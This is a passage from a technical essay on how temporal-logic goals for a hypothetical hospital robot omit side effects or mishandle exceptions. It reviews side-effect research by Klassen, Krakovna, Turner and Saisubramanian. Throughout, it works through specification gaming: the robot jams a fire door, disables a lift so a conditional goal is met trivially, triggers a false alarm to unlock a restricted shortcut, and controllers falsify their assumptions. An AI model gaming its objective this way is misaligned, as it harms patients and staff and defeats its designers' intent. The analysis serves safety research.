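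The author could add a clause at either end of this chain. G ¬wedged covers the beginning, but smoke can also get in if the robot leaves a trolley in the doorway. A clause at the other end, requiring that no operation is ever delayed, would cover all the causes, including those the author hasn't thought of. But operations are delayed for many reasons unrelated to the robot, and each such delay would make the robot's run a failure. The robot might even gain by interfering with whatever else holds up the surgeons.

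The methods for deriving ramifications help with clauses about outcomes. If the planner's model connects the door to the smoke and the smoke to the alarm, the author can forbid smoke on the ward without listing its causes, and the planner can compute which actions might produce it. Causal relationships similarly remove the need for the 2ⁿ⁺¹ laws in the circuit with a main switch.

Adding the clause "smoke never reaches the ward" may not stop the robot from wedging the door. Suppose a wedged door lets smoke in on one run in a thousand, whether or not the delivery succeeds. The satisfaction probability of the door route falls from 0.98 to 0.98 × 0.999, or about 0.979. This is still higher than the other route's 0.97, so the robot takes the door route. The formula now mentions smoke, but a run with smoke on the ward counts as one failure, the same as a run in which the robot stalls in a corridor.

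Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a general result about objectives that mention everything people value but weigh it wrongly. In their example, an agent running a restaurant cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. With the wrong weights, it may give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. More generally, suppose the range of possible outcomes is bounded, and take any outcome in which nothing people value can improve without something else they value getting worse. Some objective that rewards improvement in each thing people value will lead the agent to that outcome, however little people like it. The proof shows that such objectives exist but, as Cross and colleagues point out, not how likely anyone is to end up with one.

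### A theorem about omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) uses a model to study how bad things can get when an objective leaves something out altogether. In the model, L numbers describe the state of the world. Each measures an attribute that people value, and more is always better. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a lower bound. The robot's objective covers only J of the L attributes, where J is less than L. The objective is continuous and *strictly increasing*, which means that any rise in a covered attribute raises the score.

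Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound in that state. If one of them were higher, the robot could reduce it a little, use the freed resources to increase a covered attribute and get a better score.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, so the best total is 20, with each attribute at 5. If the objective covers only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the system raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces diversity and well-being to zero, for a total of about 14.1.

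With a lower bound of zero, the loss in this example is limited. The second theorem gives the condition under which it isn't: for any level of value, the states that the available resources allow and that are at least that good must form a compact set. Compact here means roughly that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually leaves the set, because the result either requires more resources than are available or is too bad. If this condition holds, the robot will eventually push the total value down to any level we choose, however low, provided that the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, so without compactness there is no such guarantee.

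*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) shows how much depends on the lower bounds. In one example, people value x + y, the objective is x alone, resources limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ to 20, and neither number can be negative. Maximising x gives a total of about 4.25, all of it from x. That is a loss if x and y both started at 3, but a small gain if they both started at 2. Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes any measure of value that has a floor. An agent can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get, so the condition misses some cases that matter.

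These theorems are about numerical scores, and a true-or-false formula meets only some of their conditions.

| Condition | Does a formula meet it? |
|---|---|
| The objective ignores some of what people value | Yes, if its vocabulary leaves something out |
| The objective is continuous | No, its truth value jumps from false to true |
| Any rise in a covered attribute raises the score | No, a formula that is already true can't become truer |
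| Everything competes for the same resources | Only partly, since many effects neither help nor hinder the task |
| Omitted attributes can fall far enough | This depends on the hospital and not on the formula |

The third condition matters most. A robot that earns points for each delivery can always use another lift or a clearer corridor. But once the hospital robot has delivered the medicine and docked, it only has to stay out of restricted areas. If no chance were involved, it could choose any plan that works and would have no reason to take anything more from the rest of the hospital. The argument for the first theorem would then fail, which is an advantage of formulas over open-ended rewards.

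Chance removes part of that advantage. The robot maximises a probability, which in a hospital will hardly ever reach 1. It might get from 0.98 to 0.99 by holding both lifts, and then to 0.995 by jamming every door on its way. As long as each step raises the probability, the reasoning behind the first theorem applies again, but only to things the robot can sacrifice to become more reliable. Scratching the paint doesn't make it more reliable, so it remains indifferent to the paint.

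### The same formula in another building

In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) claim an advantage for temporal logic that seems to conflict with this. They compare reinforcement learning to running a program, with the reward function as the program, the environment as its input and the agent's policy as its output. A good program should work on every input, but they argue that reward functions often don't work in every environment.

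In one example, an agent should reach a goal without ever entering a bad state. Action a₁ always puts the agent in a bad state for one step and then takes it to the goal. Action a₂ takes the agent safely to the goal with probability 1 − p, but leaves it in a bad state forever with probability p. Since a₁ always fails the task, a₂ is better for every p below 1.

Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty for each step in a bad state, and each step of delay multiplies rewards and penalties by 0.8. After discounting, the agent's expected penalty is 0.8 times the per-step penalty if it chooses a₁ and 4p times the per-step penalty if it chooses a₂. When p is 0.1, any per-step penalty above 0.16 makes the agent choose a₂. Once p reaches 0.2, the expected penalty for a₂ is at least as large as for a₁, so raising the per-step penalty can't make the agent switch to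 a₂. When p is 0.3, for example, no penalty makes it choose a₂.

The formula ¬bad U goal, which means "no bad state until the goal", doesn't have this problem. An agent that maximises the probability of satisfying it chooses a₂ for every p below 1. Littman and colleagues write a₁ at one point, but their calculation gives a₂. They use a variant of LTL whose operators have a constant chance of expiring at each step, because agents can't always learn to satisfy ordinary LTL formulas in finite time.

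The claim is correct about the formula's meaning, since ¬bad U goal means the same thing at any value of p and in any building. But somebody has to decide which states are bad, and that depends on the building. Littman and colleagues mention hitting a wall or bumping into a table, and observe that it is hard to choose a penalty for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. A formula makes the penalty unnecessary, but if the designer doesn't label dropped forks as bad, the agent is indifferent to dropping them.

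In one of their illustrations, such an agent moves through a grid of coloured cells and has to reach a red cell without touching a blue one, then go on to a green cell. The best policy goes around a wall of blue cells to reach red, then straight through the same wall to reach green, because the ban on blue ends at red. The formula is meant to allow this, but the agent would do the same if whoever wrote the formula had forgotten to extend the ban.

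The labelling function contains most of what varies between environments. Alur and colleagues call specifications "abstract" if they don't refer to particular states or actions, and note that such specifications usually rely on a simulator to supply the labels. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025) also depends on a labelling function. It trains agents to follow formulas they haven't seen before, but acknowledges that the function may be unknown, especially when the agent works from camera images. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) does without a given labelling function. Its agents learn from whether they have satisfied or violated each formula, and carry what they learn over to new formulas in environments with the same dynamics. This gives independence from the task, but not the independence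 from the environment that Littman and colleagues want.

Suppose a second hospital buys the robot and copies the formula, including the two patches. Magnets hold this hospital's fire doors open and release them when the alarm sounds, so an open door does no harm. G ¬wedged therefore excludes a good route for no benefit. The remaining routes may run past a sleep clinic, which the first hospital didn't have. The formula means the same in both hospitals, but it leaves out different effects in each, and the patches may not suit the new building.

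Saisubramanian and colleagues recount that a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea mistook the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor for dust and sucked it in. They report that this problem emerged only after the cleaners went on sale in Asia. The task was to remove dirt from the floor, as it was everywhere else, but the designers had apparently not allowed for people sleeping on it. They name the ramification and qualification problems among the practical reasons why an agent's model lacks relevant details.

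### When an omission does no harm

Leaving an effect out of the formula is harmless if every policy with the highest probability of satisfying the formula is acceptable to the people it affects. This can be because the effect doesn't matter to anyone, like slight wear on the floor under the robot's wheels, or because it can't occur, as in a simulated world that contains only coloured regions.

The task can also give some protection. A robot that floods the corridor can't get back to its dock, so it has a reason to avoid floods even though its formula doesn't mention them. According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, side effects that stop an agent from finishing its task are relatively easy to identify, while others are typically hard to spot at design time. A high success rate in testing is weak evidence that leaving an effect out of the formula is harmless, since the wedged door raises that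 rate.

Pushing an omitted attribute to its minimum isn't always bad either. In another of Neth's examples, people value x + 2y, the objective is y alone, and x + y can be at most 5. The agent reduces x as far as it can to make room for more y. This is also the best available result for people, because they value a unit of y twice as much as a unit of x.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify a more general case, in which the robot can't change the omitted attributes at all. The designer can then use an objective that treats those attributes as constants, so any improvement in the score is an equal improvement in what people value. They add that keeping a large and unknown set of attributes constant is hard, and that methods that penalise change are attempts to approximate this.

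Unless something else constrains the effects that a formula omits, it is a matter of luck whether they are harmless. Amodei and colleagues observe that the present state of a room or building may reflect what people want, so disturbing it will tend to make things worse.

A robot that avoids a side effect by luck may also start causing it when its surroundings or hardware change. Suppose the long route originally had a probability of 0.99. The robot would have used it from the start, and nobody would have noticed that the formula didn't mention the fire door. If the hospital then began storing beds on the long ramp and the probability fell to 0.95, the robot would start wedging the door open, even though its formula hadn't changed. A stronger arm could have the same result if the old arm couldn't push the door back far enough to jam it.

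## Do methods that limit side effects make up for missing clauses?

Several researchers have tried general rules, such as "change as little as possible", instead of adding a clause after each complaint. These rules would also cover effects that nobody listed.

These rules can make up for missing clauses that the formula's vocabulary can't express. If the hospital robot's planner has a fluent for whether the drip stand is upright, a rule that applies to every fluent protects the stand even though the formula can't mention it. But each method needs something else from the designer, such as a list of other people's goals or a supply of feedback, and anything missing from that input is unprotected.

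### Three kinds of side effect

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), consider a robot that carries out a plan in a place it shares with other agents. Each action has a certain outcome, and the others act only after the robot has finished. They define three kinds of side effect:

- A *fluent side effect* is a change in a fluent between the start and the end of the plan that the goal didn't ask for.
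- A *goal side effect* occurs when another agent could have achieved some goal before the plan but can't afterwards.
- A *policy side effect* occurs when another agent's particular way of reaching a goal would have worked before the plan but doesn't afterwards.

Suppose the hospital robot leaves a trolley in front of a storeroom door. The trolley's new position is a fluent side effect. If a nurse needs dressings from the storeroom, can't move the trolley, and has no other door to use, there is also a goal side effect. If there is a second door, the nurse can still get the dressings, but the usual route no longer works, which is a policy side effect.

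A planner can minimise side effects on fluents, goals or policies. For fluents, it counts the changes. For goals and policies, the designer lists the ones to protect and gives each a weight, and the planner adds up the weights of those that the plan blocks. If a goal's weight is the probability that the next agent will want to achieve it, the plan with the lowest total is the one least likely to block that agent's goal.

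### Turning side effects into costs

Klassen and colleagues rewrite the planning problem so that an existing planner, which looks for the plan with the lowest total penalty, finds the one with the fewest side effects.

One way to minimise fluent side effects is to add an action called "end" to the planning problem. It becomes available once the robot has achieved its goal, and the robot can do nothing more after it. The planner must then add one bookkeeping action for each fluent that isn't part of the goal. A zero-cost action is available if the fluent has its original value; otherwise, the only available action costs 1. A plan that leaves three fluents changed therefore costs 3, and the lowest-cost plan leaves as few fluents changed as possible.

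Goals take more work. The planner saves a copy of the state in which the robot finishes. For each goal on the list, it restores that copy and looks for a way the other agent could reach the goal. If there is none, it must add the goal's weight to the plan's penalty. For policies, it works backwards through the other agent's plan to find the conditions under which the remaining steps would still succeed.

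*Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, a later paper by Klassen, Muise and McIlraith on planning and beliefs, describes this method as creating a preference against each possible side effect. In other words, a program writes the missing clauses by going through a list, and treats them as preferences rather than strict requirements.

### Fewer changes, but not always less harm

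Klassen and colleagues tested the method on ten short planning problems. In one of them, a robot truck has to reach a factory and leaves oil on every cell it touches. Animals can't enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck can clean up to three cells. The table shows how many of the other agents' goals could not be achieved after the robot finished. It lists the four problems where there were any such goals, and the total for all ten.

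| Problem | Goals of other agents | Blocked by standard planning | Blocked when minimising changed fluents | Blocked when protecting goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Floortile-a | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Floortile-c | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Storage-c | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All ten | 27 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

In the wildlife problem, minimising changed fluents reduced the number of changes from 17 to 13 but still blocked all three goals, probably because every oily cell counts the same whether or not an animal needs to cross it. When the planner protected the goals directly, it blocked only one.

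A plan that makes fewer changes can still do more harm. In the floortile problems that Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues describe in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*, robots paint patterns on a floor and cannot stand on painted tiles. In floortile-a, minimising changes reduced the fluent side effects from six to two, but the resulting plan blocked a goal that standard planning had left achievable.

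The results for policies are similar. Standard planning blocked 40 of the 52 listed policies, minimising changed fluents blocked 33, and protecting the policies directly blocked 11. These are small numbers from a proof of concept, and Klassen and colleagues warn that much depends on the particular problem. Still, protecting a list of what other people want seems to work better than minimising the number of changes. But someone has to write the list, and a robot that protects the goals on it may do more damage to goals that aren't.

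The method also becomes slow as the model grows. Klassen and colleagues made a version of storage-c in which each object has two irrelevant duplicates. Standard planning took 0.4 seconds with or without the duplicates, but minimising changed fluents took 7.0 seconds without them and 163.5 with them. These times are from 2022, and Klassen and colleagues suggest ways to reduce them. The increase still matters because a model can reveal an unforeseen side effect only if it includes things that seemed irrelevant to the task.

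### Effects that end before the plan does

Suppose the hospital robot compares the first state with the last and chooses the most reliable of the routes that change the fewest fluents. It no longer takes the door route, because that would leave the fire door jammed open when it docks. This is an improvement, and nobody had to write G ¬wedged. But the robot takes the lift route instead. It releases the lift before it docks, so the comparison shows no change, even though the staff couldn't use the lift in the meantime.

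Protecting the staff's goals doesn't help here either, because the definition considers only what the staff can do after the robot has finished. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover agents who act at the same time as the robot. This is a serious limitation for temporal-logic goals, which are often about what happens before the robot finishes.

A designer could instead penalize differences from the initial state at every step. The robot would then be penalized for each door it opens, even if it closes the door afterward. It would also have a reason to undo other people's changes. Amodei and colleagues called this approach very naive and warned that such an agent would resist the actions of other agents and even natural changes in its environment. A hospital robot, for example, might try to stop a nurse from moving a bed.

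### Keeping options open

Another way to define harm is by what the agent can still do afterwards. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposes giving the agent an extra reward for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. Each task is to reach a particular state of the world. A task is worth γⁿ if the agent needs n steps to reach that state, where γ is slightly below 1, and 0 if the agent can't reach it. An agent that breaks a vase therefore loses the value of every task that needs the vase intact.

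On its own, this reward encourages interference. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a person who will eat it. The agent can't complete any task that involves the dish once it has been eaten, so the agent takes it off the belt before the person can eat it.

Krakovna and colleagues correct this with a *baseline policy*, which represents what would happen by default, usually if the agent did nothing. If the target state would be n′ steps away under the baseline policy, the task is worth γ to the power of n or n′, whichever is larger. Under the baseline policy the person eats the dish, so n′ is infinite and the task is worth 0 whatever the agent does. They prove that in deterministic environments this removes the incentive to interfere.

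The method was tested in small grid worlds where the quickest way to a goal breaks a vase or gets boxes permanently stuck. When the extra reward could be computed exactly, the agent caused no side effects. In the largest world, the exact computation ran out of memory. An agent using a neural network to approximate the extra reward caused about one side effect per attempt there, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

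*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner and others had introduced earlier, is similar. It penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue other objectives. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, write the reward for taking action a in state s as

R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R is the reward for the task, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Qᵢ is the best the agent could expect to do on the i-th of n other objectives if it started with the given action. The weight λ determines how much changes in the Qᵢ matter.

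Turner and colleagues tested this by revealing the true objective only after ten steps. In a world with a box, the agent with the penalty scored higher than an ordinary agent on 780 of 1,000 randomly generated true objectives. In a world where a person walks back and forth, it scored higher on only 493. The researchers are unsure why the results differ between the two worlds. The penalty therefore does not guarantee that the agent will be easy to redirect, even in worlds this small.

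The designer has to supply the other tasks or objectives, a weight and a definition of doing nothing. Turner and colleagues call the choice of baseline "more of an art than a science", and Krakovna and colleagues show why it matters with an example in which an agent opens the front door to go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The formula above compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Even if the penalty includes a forecast of the broken vase, the agent incurs it on opening the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't remove it. Once the door is open, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend comparing with a world in which the agent did nothing from the start.

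The hospital's fire door is a similar case. If the robot compares its actions with having done nothing from the start, it has a reason to free the door on its way back, because the door would otherwise be shut. If it compares them with doing nothing from now on, smoke on the ward is already part of the default, so the comparison gives it no reason to free the door.

An agent's own options are also an imperfect measure of harm to others. Klassen and colleagues point out that a tall robot can still reach something it puts on a high shelf, while shorter agents can't. *Be Considerate*, a 2022 paper by Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, addresses this by including other agents' expected future rewards in the robot's reward. Temporary harm is harder to capture. A robot that wakes four patients loses hardly any options, because the patients will fall asleep again.

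### What people believe afterwards

Besides having physical side effects, a robot's actions can change what people know. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) uses the term for changes in someone's knowledge or beliefs that the objective didn't specify. For instance, when the hospital robot jams the fire door open, staff elsewhere will still believe that the door closes by itself.

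One adaptation of the method from *Be Considerate* covers people who can't see everything. When the robot finishes, it receives an extra reward proportional to how well the person can expect to do from then on. The reward depends on both the actual state of the world and what the person has observed, because the person will act on those observations.

In one of their experiments, a simulated kitchen has a wet floor with a warning sign on it. A person can see the sign but not the water. A robot with an ordinary reward takes the shortest path and knocks the sign over, and the person slips. With the extra reward, the robot goes around the sign and loses two points by doing so. A third robot also considers the person's interests but assumes that the person can see everything, including the water, so it knocks the sign over too.

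True beliefs can do harm too. In another experiment, if the robot leaves a cupboard open, the person sees the food inside but not that it has expired, eats it and gets sick. Only the robot that takes account of what the person can observe closes the cupboard.

Klassen and colleagues wrote the possible human policies by hand, and the method penalises a false belief only if it makes the person do worse. A designer who wants to prevent false beliefs even when they do no harm needs a model of what people believe. The later paper on planning with epistemic preferences provides one. Its planner can apply a general preference, such as that everyone should have true beliefs, to every agent and every fact.

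One of the test problems shows the danger of such a general rule. Eight agents each have a secret and can move around and make announcements. The planner needed 7 actions to achieve the goal alone. With added preferences for true beliefs, it produced a plan with 32 actions that satisfied 60 of the 64 preferences. Since eight agents can each learn eight secrets, nearly every agent ended up knowing nearly every secret. This could be harmful outside a puzzle, for example if the secrets were patients' diagnoses in a hospital.

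### Learning from complaints and corrections

A designer can have the agent learn which side effects people mind, rather than write a general rule. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) gives the agent a second objective, to avoid a penalty that it learns from feedback. People can approve or reject individual actions, correct the agent as it works, or demonstrate the task. A program then generalises from this feedback to new situations.

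The original task still has priority, but the designer allows some *slack*, the amount of task performance the agent may give up to avoid the penalty. To find the smallest slack that avoids all known side effects, the method solves the task twice, once normally and once without the harmful actions, and takes the difference in performance. For the hospital robot, we could measure slack in satisfaction probability. If people object to both the wedged door and the held lift, the best remaining route has a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.98, so the slack must be at least 0.03.

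With enough slack, the robot takes a slightly less reliable route to avoid an effect it has learned about. A robot that only maximises the probability of satisfying its goal would never do this.

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks such as pushing a box across a room without dirtying a rug. The agent greatly reduced its penalties with about 500 answers to randomly chosen questions. Corrections needed fewer samples, but somebody had to watch the agent constantly. Demonstrations were easier to give but less reliable, because they contain no information about situations the demonstrator never enters.

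The feedback was much less useful when the agent's description of the world left out the type of floor surface. Pushing a box over a rug then looks the same as pushing it over bare floor, so the agent receives contradictory feedback about what seems to be a single action. More complaints about the rug don't help, because the agent can't connect them to the rug.

That method covers harm that follows immediately from an action. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to harm that depends on a whole run. For example, passengers may tolerate a self-driving car that splashes through one puddle but not one that does it all the time. A program learns a small automaton from runs that people have labelled by severity. The automaton reads the propositions true at each step and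 predicts how bad the run will be.

This resembles the automaton that a planner builds from a temporal-logic formula, so the program is in effect learning a missing clause. The designer still has to provide the propositions and the labelling function, and the learned clause can't cover anything that those propositions can't express.

### Planning for several formulas at once

A designer who isn't sure which formula is right can give the robot several. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, let a planner work with a set of temporal-logic formulas and a probability that each is the one the user meant. They consider four policies for the robot:

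- Satisfy the most likely formula and ignore the rest.
- Satisfy as many formulas as possible.
- Maximise the total probability of the formulas it satisfies, which they call *minimum regret*.
- Drop the least likely formulas, up to a chosen level of risk, and apply minimum regret to the others.

These were tested on a robot arm that sets a dinner table with eight objects. The arm has to place the dinner plate, the small plate and the bowl in that order, because they form a stack. A program used 30 demonstrations to produce 25 candidate formulas. The correct formula was only the fourth most likely of the 25. The most likely formula lacked one of the ordering constraints.

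When the robot followed only the most likely formula, it violated the correct order in 8 of 20 runs. With minimum regret, it made no ordering mistakes in 20 runs on the real arm and 3 in 20,000 simulated runs. This is the clearest case here of a method making up for a missing clause in temporal logic, because the other candidate formulas supplied the constraint that the most likely one lacked. Minimum regret required a larger automaton, with 3,025 states instead of 193.

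The same approach would help the hospital robot even if nobody was confident that the fire door mattered. Suppose the robot gives probability q to the formula with the clause G ¬wedged and 1 − q to the original formula. The door route can satisfy only the original formula, so its expected score is 0.98 × (1 − q). The lift route satisfies either formula with probability 0.97. The robot therefore avoids the door when q exceeds about 0.01.

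But minimum regret weights requirements only by how likely they are, not by how much harm they prevent. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, a formula with probability 0.8 conflicts with two others, with probabilities 0.05 and 0.15. The agent satisfies the first and ignores the others. It would do the same if one of the unlikely formulas protected someone's life.

The designer also has to supply the propositions, the labelling function and a set of candidate formulas. In the dinner-table task, the eight propositions record only whether each object is in its place, so none of the 25 candidate formulas, alone or combined, can forbid the robot from chipping a plate.

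### Making a formula easier to learn

*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2026) uses "under-specified" for a different problem, in which a specification gives a learning algorithm too little guidance to find a good policy. The paper's program, AutoSpec, works with formulas in a fragment of temporal logic, which describe tasks such as reaching one region and then another while avoiding a third. If the agent succeeds less often than the user requires, AutoSpec tries to refine the formula.

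It can refine the formula by shrinking a target region or enlarging a forbidden one, adding a waypoint, restricting where a stage of the task may start, or adding an alternative path. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the refined formula also satisfies the original.

In one test, part of the target region was a trap from which the agent couldn't continue. AutoSpec removed the trap from the target, and the success rate rose from 15% to 85%. In larger, randomly generated mazes with 100 rooms, refinement raised the success rate from about 20% to about 60%. But AutoSpec needs some successful runs to learn from, so it couldn't help when the underlying algorithm never completed a stage of the task.

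None of this adds a requirement that the author forgot. AutoSpec evaluates a refinement by whether the agent satisfies the formula more often. It finds the trap because the trap makes the agent fail. The wedged fire door makes the hospital robot succeed more often, so AutoSpec doesn't detect it as a fault. If the hospital requires a 95% success rate, the route through the door already achieves 98%, so AutoSpec doesn't change the formula.

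The proof that the refined formula is at least as strict as the original doesn't help either, because the extra strictness may have nothing to do with what the hospital wants. Suppose the hospital raises its requirement to 99%. AutoSpec places a new waypoint around the midpoints of successful runs. If most of those runs go through the fire door, the waypoint could end up there, and the refined formula would then require the robot to take the route the hospital would object to.

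## What goes wrong when exceptions are left out of a goal, and when they are written in?

A formula can also go wrong because of a requirement it does contain. The hospital robot's rule G ¬restricted allows no exceptions, although it probably needs some that nobody can fully list. The hospital examples and their numbers are again made up.

### An evacuation through the isolation unit

In the earlier fire alarm example, the robot can clear the corridor for patients' beds only by backing into the isolation unit. If it enters the unit, its probability of satisfying the goal drops to 0. If it stays, there may be one chance in a thousand that the fire goes out and the robot can finish its delivery. The optimal policy is therefore to stay and block the beds.

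Suppose a porter pushes the robot into the unit. The robot could then leave and deliver the medicine, stop in the doorway, or drive around among infectious patients, and every one of these policies would score 0, as it would after any entry into a restricted area. The hospital still wants its medicine, and F(delivered ∧ F docked) could still come true. But the formula joins the two requirements with "and", so once one has been violated, meeting the other can't raise the score.

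If the robot can't avoid a violation from the start, every policy has value 0. This would happen if the hospital enlarged the isolation unit to include the robot's dock, because the label at step 0 would then contain *restricted*. A planner that knows the probabilities can at least report that the best achievable value is 0, which would alert the author. A learning agent rewarded only for satisfying the formula would never get a reward.

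### New instructions and ranked rules

An operator might try to help by sending the robot a new goal, such as "leave the unit". *Incremental LTLf Synthesis*, by De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues (2026), studies agents that receive new goals while they are still working on an old one. The new goal applies from the moment it arrives, but the original goal still applies to the whole run, including what has already happened. If the robot has already broken the original goal, no strategy can satisfy both. Their algorithm detects such conflicts, but they leave the choice of which goal to drop to future work.

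They use a version of temporal logic for finite runs, in which the agent succeeds as soon as some finite beginning of the run satisfies the formula. A robot that had delivered the medicine and docked before the porter pushed it into the unit would already have succeeded, but this doesn't help a robot still carrying the medicine.

Another remedy is to let the agent break rules as little as possible. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods for automated driving, describes "rulebooks" that rank traffic rules by importance, so that a car may cross a line to avoid an obstacle. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) belongs to the same line of work. "Lexicographic" means that a lower-ranked rule matters only when plans tie on every rule above it.

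Suppose the hospital ranks keeping out of restricted areas first and delivering second, and measures a violation by the number of steps the robot spends inside. The ranking restores guidance for a robot already in the isolation unit, which now takes the quickest way out and then delivers the medicine. But it doesn't supply the missing exception, so a robot in the corridor can still block the beds, because staying there keeps its violations at zero. If the hospital ranks delivery first instead, the robot will cut through the unit on ordinary days whenever that is more reliable. Neither order works, because neither rule covers blocking the beds.

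### A condition the robot can make false

The author could instead write the exceptions into the formula. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) shows the usual way of doing this, which is to split a rule into a premise and a conclusion and put the exceptions in the premise. For example, the robot can't reach the ward when the lift is out of order, so the author might replace "deliver" with "if the lift works, deliver":

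G lift_works → F delivered

A conditional A → B means the same as ¬A ∨ B, so the formula is true if the robot delivers the medicine or if the lift ever stops working.

Suppose the lift never fails on its own, and the robot satisfies the formula with probability 0.90 by trying to deliver. The robot can also satisfy it by forcing the lift's doors, which disables the lift with probability 0.99. If the doors hold, the robot can still try to deliver, which brings the total to 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.999. The optimal policy is therefore to try to break the lift first, and the medicine arrives in fewer than one run in a hundred. A robot with no hostile aim would do this, because forcing the doors is the most reliable way to make the formula true.

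The condition also causes trouble if the lift fails through no fault of the robot. After a one-minute fault, G lift_works is permanently false, so the formula is true whatever the robot does. Every policy then scores 1, and the robot has no reason to deliver anything after the repair. The formula also failed to guide the robot in the evacuation, where every policy scored 0.

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from flight control. A system must meet its deadlines if fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st plane arrives, the condition is false, and a controller built to satisfy only this conditional requirement may stop serving any planes. Ignoring the extra plane or responding a little more slowly would be much better.

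A narrower condition reduces this problem. Under G((request ∧ lift_works) → F delivered), the robot may ignore only the requests that arrive while the lift is out of order. But a robot that can keep the lift out of order still never has to deliver anything.

### An alarm the robot can raise

For the evacuation, the author might replace G ¬restricted with G(restricted → emergency), where *emergency* is true while the fire alarm is sounding. The robot may now enter the isolation unit during a fire, but also whenever the alarm sounds for any other reason, including when the robot itself has pressed the button. If the permitted route succeeds with probability 0.95, and the shortcut through the unit succeeds with probability 0.97 even with the detour to the alarm button, the robot will raise a false alarm.

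The author could redefine *emergency* to mean that there really is a fire. But that relies on a detector, and the robot may be able to set off the detector or, worse, start a fire. It is safer to use something the robot can't influence, such as a signal only the fire officer can send.

Even then, the robot can use the exception for the wrong purpose. If the hospital tests its alarm system every Wednesday and the test includes the fire officer's signal, the robot can wait until Wednesday and then take the shortcut. It still meets its goal, because "eventually" sets no deadline. To prevent this, the author would have to specify the purposes for which the robot may enter the unit, as well as the times.

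The exception also allows the robot to enter the unit but doesn't require it to. During a real fire, the robot will decide whether to back into the unit and let the beds past based on which option makes a successful delivery more likely.

### Which side should give way

The lift and the alarm cause trouble for the same reason. The conditional "restricted → emergency" only rules out being in a restricted area when there is no emergency. The robot can satisfy it by staying out or by causing an emergency. The hospital means for the robot to stay out, because the robot's route is supposed to depend on whether there is an emergency. But the formula is equivalent to "¬emergency → ¬restricted", and neither version specifies which fact should depend on the other. The state constraint in the two-switch circuit also lacked this causal direction.

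Causal laws solved the problem in the circuit by specifying what the program should infer, but they don't solve this one. The robot's model can be completely correct about causes, including that pressing the button makes the alarm sound, and the planner uses that model to find the trick. The formula doesn't state which facts the robot may change to satisfy it.

### Controllers that break their assumptions

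Researchers have seen this happen in working software. In *reactive synthesis*, a tool automatically builds a controller that is guaranteed to satisfy a formula whatever its surroundings do. Often no such controller exists. For instance, no controller can ensure that a robot gets through a doorway if somebody may stand in it forever. So an engineer adds an environment assumption, and the tool looks for a controller that satisfies "assumption → guarantee".

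Bloem and colleagues compare this to a football coach who promises the team's owners a win if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by working hard to win or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

Their technical example is a controller that must grant every request at the next step. It may assume that requests never stop coming and that nobody repeats a request before receiving a grant. If the controller never grants anything, then after the first request the environment must either repeat it too early or stop making requests. Either way, one of the assumptions is false, so the controller satisfies its formula without granting anything.

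A partial repair is to require the controller to satisfy its safety guarantees for as long as the environment satisfies its safety assumptions. This rules out the trick in the example. But Bloem and colleagues show that the trick works again if the guarantee is only that each request *eventually* gets a grant, because there is no step at which the controller has violated that guarantee.

### A robot in a maze

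Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, show a real tool producing such controllers. GR(1) is a fragment of temporal logic for which synthesis is comparatively fast. In their example, a robot and a moving obstacle share a maze with three columns and two rows. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so the robot and the obstacle can change rows only in the middle column. The robot must keep returning to the upper left and lower right cells. It may assume that the obstacle keeps returning to the other two corners, and so will always move out of the way eventually.

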